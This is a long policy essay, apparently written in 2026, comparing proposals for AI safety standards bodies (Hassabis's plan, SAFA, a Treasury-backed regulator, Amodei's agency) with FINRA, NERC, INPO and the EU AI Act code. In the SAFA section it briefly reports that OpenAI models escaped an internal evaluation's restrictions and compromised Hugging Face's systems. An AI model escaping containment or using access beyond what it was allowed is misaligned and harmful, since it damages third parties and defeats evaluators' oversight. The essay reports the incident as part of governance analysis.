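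Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. With five experts on a nine-member board, for example, the other four members could not pass a rule by themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he wants industry to pay most of the cost because the body would need substantial funds to attract top technical talent and pay for large-scale testing.

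Hassabis expected prestige to draw companies in during the voluntary stage, because an invitation to be tested would mark a company as a leader. That prestige would have to outweigh the extra profit from releasing early. It might do so for a newcomer seeking recognition, but that seems less likely for a company that everyone already regards as a leader.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a related criticism. He argued that bodies such as the Basel committee on banking succeeded because countries or firms that ignored their standards faced penalties. Without penalties, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's second stage would address this lack of penalties.

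The plan also would not have stopped the government from forcing a company to withdraw a model that had passed every test. TechCentral notes that the body's tests could have given Anthropic a predictable review before launch and an orderly way to fix flaws afterward, but that the government would have kept the export-control powers it used in June. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI still endorsed the proposal within about a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point for discussion.

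On July 20 Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a similar body of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give technology companies and Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking, a larger part in setting standards.

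The plan apparently didn't settle which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, or what the SEC's role would be. The SEC was a little odd as a choice of agency because it supervises securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held, although both were considering going public.

### A stalled order and a private substitute

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order but did not go through with it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. It is not clear whether the draft grew out of Bessent's plan. 李 attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the explanation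 that the order won too little support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since outside opposition can weaken support within a government.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. West Basin's users had bargained knowing that a judge would decide if they failed to agree, but the AI companies had no such prospect. If their talks collapsed, each company would most likely continue under its own rules, at least until the government intervened again as it had in June.

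The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began talks before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. On September 24, The Information reported that the planned body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would have no government oversight.

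The summer's accidents had made the case for common standards more urgent. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how, in July, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack also exposed a limit of Hassabis's plan, since a review shortly before release may come too late for models that do damage during testing.

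李 gives the fullest list of what SAFA would do:

- support testing by third parties before companies deploy their models
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out safety commitments they have already made
- set up a system for accrediting independent auditors

The third task may be the most useful, because a promise to "test for serious risks" lets a company choose the tests. The fourth could come too late for the first round of audits. Companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), and SAFA's founders were aiming to launch it around then or in early 2027.

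The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its evaluations with others. CAISI also had no permanent head after its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The founders had not yet divided the work between SAFA and CAISI, and if both test a model and reach different conclusions, someone will have to decide which result counts.

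They had not settled the membership rules either, or what would happen to a company that ignored a standard. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The provisional list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advised CAISI. People with such backgrounds know the subject well, but a body that claims to be independent of both the companies and the government would have to explain these ties.

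| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis proposal | Treasury-backed plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public authority behind it** | None | US government | SEC | None |
| **Main source of money** | Industry | Industry | Undecided | Not reported |
| **Testing of models** | Publishes advice on methods | Reviews models before release | Undecided | Supports outside testers, may also test |
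| **Companies covered** | Six members | All frontier developers | Undecided | Undecided, Meta probably outside at first |

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from people who spoke anonymously to one publication. OpenAI confirmed in its statement that the talks took place, but not the list of tasks or the candidates. An aggregator reported a launch in October, but no better source has confirmed it. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted on December 2, reviewed the developers' efforts since September and mentioned the White House Accord but no new standards body. By then Amodei, who prefers a statutory agency, had moved on to outlining legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

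A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve much, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new body. The Forum's record partly supports this criticism, since three years of meetings have produced useful exchanges but no binding rules. SAFA would differ if it could require companies to submit to tests. Whether it will have that power is among the questions its founders have not yet decided.

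### The dispute over membership

On September 13, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but in remarks quoted by The Straits Times he questioned who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests they protect.

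SAFA's reported plans give this complaint some support. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. These companies would avoid the early tests, but they might also have no part in drafting standards that may bind them in a few years. Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared this and also feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers.

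Meta has a different objection, which a seat on the board would not resolve. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta nonetheless belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it seems to accept voluntary exchange but not common rules.

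The founders can partly answer the charge that the companies only wanted a private club. Hassabis's July plan exempted start-ups, treated open and closed models alike, gave the open-source community a place on the board and called for government involvement from the start. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was still calling for official standards and a regulator. SAFA is less open than Hassabis's plan partly because the government withdrew.

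Some critics would still object to public oversight. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. An exemption for small developers would address much of this objection if it also covered companies that adapt another developer's large model.

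It would not help the leading open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Their best models are no longer far behind the best closed American ones. Tom's Hardware cites a September Mozilla estimate that put the gap at just over four months. If that is right, the best open-weight models would easily count as frontier under the Forum's definition, which compares a new model with models in wide use for at least a year. So the technical case for leaving these developers out of the first round is weak.

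Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls for restraint suspicious because Chinese open-weight models are undercutting American ones on price, though she also believes the companies are truly worried about the risks. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire is more concerned about the open-weight models themselves, since third parties can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and then distribute the modified version. A developer can have a commercial motive for supporting a good rule, so the motive does not show whether the rule is good.

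It is more useful to ask how a given rule would work for open and closed models. A test for biological risks before release could apply equally to both, but a duty to repair flaws after release could not. Hassabis's plan relied on a managed process for patching such flaws, which a company can carry out when it runs the model on its own servers. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A neutrally worded rule could therefore prevent open release altogether, and the companies most affected would have good reason to want a vote on it.

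Chinese developers make the problem harder. Hassabis wanted his standards to apply regardless of a model's origin but did not explain how an American body would make a company such as DeepSeek submit its models. The government has some leverage over a foreign company that sells a service in the US, because it can restrict access to the market, but much less over one that posts its model online for free.

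## Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

Before SAFA can enforce a standard, its founders have to decide who would look for breaches, who would impose penalties and who would hear appeals. American brokers, electric utilities and nuclear operators each have a private body that sets industry standards. All three bodies have failed at least once, and they share the work with government in different ways. A federal agency approves the brokers' rules and can rewrite them. The utilities' regulator can approve a standard or send it back, but cannot change the text. The nuclear operators' institute has no legal power, and no agency approves its standards.

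### FINRA and the SEC

Congress put the stock exchanges under the SEC in 1934. In 1938 it let brokers who traded outside the exchanges form their own regulatory associations, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms.

The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered national association, and FINRA is the only general one. Until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead. Now a firm that FINRA expels has no such alternative. Developer C in the earlier example could stay outside the agreement and remain in business, but a broker in C's position would have to close.

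FINRA's rule on the financial exploitation of older customers was made in a fairly typical way. A broker might suspect that a relative or a fraudster was draining an elderly customer's account, but a firm that delayed a withdrawal risked breaking other FINRA rules. In October 2015 FINRA published a draft that would let firms temporarily hold suspicious withdrawals. It collected comments, revised the text and filed it with the SEC in October 2016. The SEC published it for more comments and approved it in February 2017, and it took effect a year later. A firm can hold the money for 15 business days, and for 10 more if its own review supports the suspicion. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover securities trades as well, which FINRA declined to do at first but did in 2022.

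The SEC must approve a rule proposed by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) if the rule is consistent with the securities laws. It normally has 45 days from publication to decide, and can take up to 240 if it opens formal proceedings. It can also repeal or rewrite an SRO's existing rules on its own initiative, a power Congress broadened in 1975.

Thomas writes that a wholesale change to a rule often takes a few months. The SEC's part of this case did take less than four months, but sixteen months passed between the published draft and the approval. FINRA also has many rules in progress at once. According to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On ‘FINRA Forward’*, Cook described more than 20 initiatives in 2026, including one to make electronic delivery the default for documents sent to investors.

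The SEC's approval may be a weaker check than it sounds because the SEC has so much to approve. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) collected about 33,000 SEC filings from the Federal Register, the vast majority of which the SEC had made on behalf of SROs. Thomas expects this to be less of a problem in AI, where an agency would have only a handful of companies to watch.

FINRA's staff also examine firms, investigate suspected violations and bring charges. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*, FINRA is one of a few SROs that write rules, enforce them and judge cases, while the stock exchanges only write and enforce rules.

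The case of John Saad, a manager at an insurance company's brokerage in Atlanta, went through every stage of this system. In 2006 Saad claimed expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he had not taken. His employer fired him, and FINRA charged him in 2007. A panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry barred him from the business. FINRA's appeals council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC upheld it in 2010. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had not dealt with mitigating facts Saad had raised. The SEC upheld the bar again. In 2017 the court asked the SEC to consider a new Supreme Court decision on penalties, and in 2020 the court rejected Saad's last challenge.

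Saad contested a case over a false expense claim for thirteen years and could not work as a broker for most of that time, because a FINRA bar, unlike a fine, takes effect before the SEC hears the appeal. If an AI regulator suspended an unsafe model, the suspension would also need to take effect before appeals were heard, or the developer could keep selling the model until the last court had ruled. Brokers are bringing constitutional challenges to FINRA's power to act this quickly.

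Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas. He mentions a complaint that FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. He thinks Congress could avoid that problem by writing different terms into the law for an AI body.

### How brokers overcharged customers under SEC supervision

NASD, FINRA's predecessor, failed badly in the 1990s, when the SEC had been supervising it for more than half a century. NASD then owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A 1994 study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 20⅛.

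If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices must be at least 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes would lose at least $250 to the dealers, instead of as little as $125. Soon after newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks started using odd eighths, and the gaps in those stocks fell by nearly half.

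In August 1996 the SEC published its own report on NASD, which concluded that Nasdaq dealers had followed a pricing convention that hurt customers and that NASD had not properly investigated the evidence. The SEC also found that dealers had too much influence over NASD's rules, discipline and admission of new members, and that NASD had pursued a group of small trading firms unusually hard after the large dealers complained about them. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on enforcement and surveillance, and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing bodies.

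NASD had compulsory membership, a rulebook, inspectors and a federal supervisor, which is most of what supporters of an AI SRO ask for. Two professors could find the pattern that exposed the dealers because Nasdaq's quotes were available for study. Nobody outside an AI company can study its safety tests unless the company publishes them, so a supervisor that relied on the SRO for its information might take longer to notice a similar failure.

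FINRA may be trying to undo part of the 1996 settlement. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. If the report is right, anyone who wants to copy FINRA for AI should say whether they mean a board with a public majority or an industry one.

### NERC and the blackout of 2003

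Electric utilities tried a voluntary system for 35 years. After a blackout in the Northeast in 1965, they founded the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to write operating policies for the high-voltage grid. NERC could criticize a utility that broke the policies but could not fine it. The utilities had a stronger common interest than AI developers do, because they shared a physical network and a failure at one could black out its neighbors within minutes.

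FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its power lines. On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, three major lines sagged into trees and switched off within about 40 minutes. The alarm software in the company's control room had failed, so the operators did not know how serious the problem was. The overload spread, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's policies. Its first recommendation was to make the reliability standards mandatory and to penalize violations.

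In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a private organization to write and enforce standards for the electric grid, rather than giving FERC the whole job. FERC chose NERC in 2006. A private body had a practical advantage because the grid crosses the Canadian border. An American agency cannot regulate utilities in Ontario, but authorities in both countries can adopt standards from the same organization.

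Teams of industry specialists draft a NERC standard. The draft then needs two-thirds approval in a weighted vote, in which utilities, large customers and other groups vote by sector. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the utilities, adopts the standard and files it with FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, and can order NERC to write a standard on a subject that it thinks needs one. FERC cannot write the standard itself, and must by law give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

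NERC initially submitted 107 standards. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and kept the other 24 pending, mostly because they left important details for regional bodies to fill in. It also told NERC to improve 56 of the 83 it had approved. Withholding approval from those 56 would have left fewer enforceable rules for the summer, when demand for power is highest. The approved standards became mandatory that June.

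FERC's response to an attack on a substation shows how its power to order a standard works. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC filed one in 11 weeks. It required utilities to identify substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC thought "widespread" was too vague but could not delete the word itself, so in November it approved the standard and directed NERC to remove the word, which NERC did the following year.

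FERC can also choose not to use its power to order a standard. In February 2011, cold weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance, and FERC did not order a mandatory standard. In February 2021, a worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas. FERC approved mandatory standards for cold weather that August.

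Regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which NERC reviews and files with FERC. A company can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a blackout in Florida. Electricity suppliers pay for NERC's work through charges that FERC approves, and they pass the cost on to customers.

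When NERC became a regulator, it already had many written rules, because utilities had been drafting and revising operating policies since 1968. Congress could therefore make a working system binding. AI developers have no comparable set of rules, so a statute that made their common standards mandatory now would give regulators little to enforce.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every company that owned a reactor, because another accident anywhere in the United States might have ended nuclear power there. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, to set higher standards than the government required and to check whether plants met them. Every American nuclear utility joined. Thomas points out that INPO is an unsupervised self-regulatory organization,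 since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not approve its standards or hear appeals from its decisions.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who spend around two weeks watching operators work and talking to them. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5 and sends a report to the utility's chief executive. The public does not see the reports. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this as powerful pressure, because few executives wanted to be known among colleagues as the one who might cause the next accident.

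The utilities own a mutual company that insures their plants against damage. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Owners have a further reason to care about one another's plants because federal law requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident causes more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance covers.

Confidentiality helps INPO's inspectors, because people say less when they expect their words to be published. It also means outsiders have to take the ratings on trust. An advocacy group sued the NRC for INPO reports that the agency held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. The court reasoned that INPO had provided the reports voluntarily and might stop if the agency released them.

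INPO could not embarrass every utility into improving. It criticized the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for years, and by Rees's account the company's leaders did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and on March 31 it ordered the plant to shut down. It later fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time.

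INPO had identified the problem long before the NRC acted, but its criticism changed little until the plant was closed and the company was paying for a plant that could not produce electricity. INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan and wrote a scathing assessment of senior management, and in early 1988 the chief executive and the president both left. The NRC did not let the plant restart until April 1989.

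A second inspector adds less protection when both inspectors rely on the same company for their information. In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and use both as models for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. American reactors did have far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the industry's own consortium, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s also mostly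 had local monopolies, so a utility in Georgia could teach one in Pennsylvania how to run a safer plant without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers.

The table sets out who does what in the three industries.

| | FINRA (securities) | NERC (electricity) | INPO (nuclear power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes a rule** | FINRA's staff and board | Industry drafting teams, followed by a ballot and a board vote | INPO's staff and member utilities |
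| **Who can block or change it** | SEC can block it or rewrite it | FERC can send it back or order a new one, but not rewrite it | Only the members |
| **Who inspects** | FINRA, and the SEC | Regional bodies under NERC, and FERC | INPO's teams. The NRC inspects separately under its own rules |
| **Who punishes** | FINRA, and the SEC | Regional bodies and NERC, and FERC | INPO through ratings and peer pressure, the insurer through premiums. The NRC can fine or close a plant under its own rules |
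| **Who hears appeals** | FINRA's council, then the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, then FERC, then a federal court | No public body |
| **Who pays** | Brokerage firms | Electricity suppliers and their customers | Member utilities |
| **Can a company stay out?** | No | No | Legally yes, but it would have trouble getting insurance |

In all three industries, a public agency can act against a company without waiting for the private body to act. The agencies differ much more in how closely they control the private body's rules. INPO has the least formal supervision, which is workable partly because the NRC has a full set of rules to enforce and its own inspectors, some of them stationed permanently at each plant. An AI institute modeled on INPO would have no such agency to regulate alongside it in the United States today.

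### An AI body on FINRA's model

Thomas gives the most complete plan for an AI SRO. Congress would create a new agency with a role like the SEC's, and that agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's regulator. Companies would have to join if they passed thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending. Every member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. With twelve members, the independent directors would need thirteen seats for a majority. Thomas asks only for a balance between the two groups, which is less than the SEC required of NASD after 1996.

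He illustrates the plan with a model that scores above a set threshold on a test for biological risks. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose fines, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. The agency's power to sue is important because the Forum's board would include the offender and its competitors.

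Some people who rarely want more regulation support the idea. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among the idea's backers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) favors it for its speed. A year earlier, the same outlet had published a call to abolish self-regulatory organizations (SROs), including FINRA, as unaccountable private bodies that exercise government powers.

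*Governing AI Without Agencies* offers a legal reason to prefer an SRO. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law and companies can more easily challenge its rules. But Thomas's plan would still need an agency to approve the SRO's rules, and companies could challenge those approvals too.

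Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy are more worried about who pays. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body on FINRA's model could work, but they would split its job into three parts with separate money:

- **Specifications** define what counts as "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for them.
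- **Infrastructure** is the shared software and equipment for running tests. AI companies should pay for it, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation** is the testing of actual models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work should do it, and the article suggests pairing RAND's security expertise with that of a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

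FINRA writes the rules, inspects and collects the fees, so a forum that leaves enforcement to public regulators would be a very different organization under the same label. Dividing these roles responds to a fear that AI companies would come to control their own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this danger to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them.

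The comparison is strongest where a company can choose its examiner. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and the agencies knew this. A broker must by law pay FINRA and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Industry money is therefore less dangerous in a single compulsory body than in a market of competing evaluators. The 1996 report still gives reason to worry, because dealers influenced NASD mainly through its committees and did not need to threaten its budget.

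Nguyen and colleagues also want the body that tests leading models to decide in advance who sees its findings, a condition no securities regulator has had to meet. A body that tested every leading model before release would hold information that foreign spies would be eager to get, and some of its findings would be national secrets, such as the discovery that a model can break into a particular kind of military system. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials with clearance. Otherwise, they fear, classification will spread and the body will become an extension of the intelligence agencies.

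They also want companies to commit both access and funding under agreements that last several years. Today, developers decide release by release whether evaluators can see a model. FINRA's examiners do not need a broker's permission to inspect its records. An AI body that had to request access to each model would have less power than INPO, whose members expect an inspection every two years.

### Amodei's federal agency

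In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to make the final decision. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration because airplanes, like AI models, are useful but can kill many people if designed badly. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favoritism.

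Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the two proposals also differ in timing. Hassabis' body would begin with voluntary reviews, whereas Amodei's agency could block a release from its first day. Amodei's approach avoids a voluntary stage, which the companies with the riskiest models may be the last to join, but it would require tests good enough to justify banning a product from the start. FERC faced a similar choice in 2007, when it approved 56 standards that it also wanted NERC to improve.

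In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, like the NRC's resident inspectors. Government agencies or licensed third parties would conduct the tests, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable in court for harm they caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Keeping companies liable matters if an SRO's standard turns out to be weak, because a company that met the standard might try to use it as a defense.

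Amodei's plan depends less on industry rules than Thomas's does, but it may depend just as much on industry knowledge. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airplane, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the FAA's supervision of these employees. A new AI agency would probably have even fewer experts relative to its task, and could come to rely on AI companies in the same way.

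Amodei would allow private evaluators to test models, with government authorizing and inspecting them. Thomas objects that this would duplicate work. To validate an evaluator's results, the public body would have to develop and run its own tests, and by then it might as well have tested the model itself. He would let a self-regulatory organization do the audits directly, or set requirements for how auditors work, since compliance with those is easier to check than results. If developers could choose among licensed evaluators, the evaluators would also have an incentive to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did when the issuers they rated chose them. The government could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to developers.

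The Cato Institute (2026) identifies a problem that every supervised SRO shares. Loose government supervision lets a private body exercise public power without answering to the public, but tight supervision makes it as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on. It argues that supervision in securities regulation has tightened over the decades. FINRA still does most of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly determines the rules.

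The choice can differ from rule to rule. Under the fast track for minor changes that Thomas borrows from finance, an SRO could update a list of test questions immediately but would need the agency's consent to change the threshold for blocking a model. This would not settle every case, because new questions can make a test much easier to pass, and the agency would have to notice.

Neither an agency nor an SRO can enforce safety tests that have not been developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) faults an OpenAI framework for specifying limits on state law in far more detail than thresholds, measurement methods and the bodies that would assess models. Nguyen and colleagues think the science of testing is too immature for a regulator to certify that a model is safe. They would have the regulator certify a developer's procedures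 and continuing monitoring instead, and say openly that its early judgments are provisional. FINRA similarly assesses whether a firm had reasonable procedures to prevent misconduct, accepting that some employees will break the rules anyway.

### The case for public control

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) might do part of the work. But in a 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, he argues that its role must be narrow and that it cannot replace public oversight. He also worries that the government will respond to alarming news about AI by locking in a system that benefits a few large companies and their investors. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, wants workers and civil society to take part in decisions.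 In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the July attack on Hugging Face should end the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives can take the government's place.

The older cases support Steele's main point. NERC's policies, then voluntary, did not prevent the 2003 blackout, and INPO could not change Peach Bottom until the NRC closed it. The odd-eighths affair supports the stronger claim that even an SRO with a public supervisor can serve its largest members for years. But Steele's objection has little force against Thomas's proposal, which gives a federal agency the final say over rules and penalties. It applies more directly to SAFA, which has no public authority behind it.

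Wilkins's point about participation is harder for Thomas to answer. Public comment and independent directors give outsiders a say, but those outsiders may know much less than the companies' representatives. NASD's record suggests that knowledgeable insiders can dominate a committee without outvoting anyone. Amodei's agency would answer to elected officials, which helps only if those officials are not close to the companies.

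In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose giving a new agency a much wider job. The agency would require safety tests, but it would also encourage competition and protect personal data, because the same few technology companies control much of the data, computing and distribution that AI depends on. An agency with several goals might be harder for frontier developers to capture, since other companies and consumer groups would also have reasons to watch it. It would also take longer to set up, and its safety staff would have to compete with other divisions for attention.

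Both a supervised SRO and an agency would need an act of Congress. Democrats are due to take control of both houses in January 2027 and may pass an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Some lawmakers want to go further than any of these plans. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A private body would have little credibility writing the standard for such a ban, because its members would be deciding whether they could stay in business.

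## Laws that turn negotiated AI standards into duties

The European Union and three American states have attached legal consequences to AI safety standards without first creating a self-regulatory organization. In the EU, a company can show that it obeys the AI Act by following a code that AI companies helped negotiate. California and New York make large developers publish their own safety rules and follow them. Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor, and California has started to regulate the auditors.

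### Who wrote the EU code

The AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that puts one on the European market. If the model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

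Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how thorough they must be. The Act left those details to a code of practice and required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to organize the drafting.

Independent experts, rather than the companies, wrote the code. The AI Office appointed 13 of these experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups, and they published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment. The model providers also had separate workshops with the experts. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

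The companies had a reason to help finish the code, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025. This fallback was vaguer than the one in West Basin, where the referee had proposed a specific cut, because nobody had seen the rules the Commission would write.

On August 1, 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate. Until then, a provider that followed it could not be sure the AI Office would accept this as compliance.

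### The safety and security chapter

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it has to examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators, and reports the results to the AI Office around the time of release. It also has to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

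Each signatory still defines its own levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept, though it has to justify these choices to the AI Office. The two developers in the earlier example, one of which gave a model one try at a set of hacking tasks while the other gave it ten, could therefore both sign the code and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. But an official could now ask each of them to defend its method.

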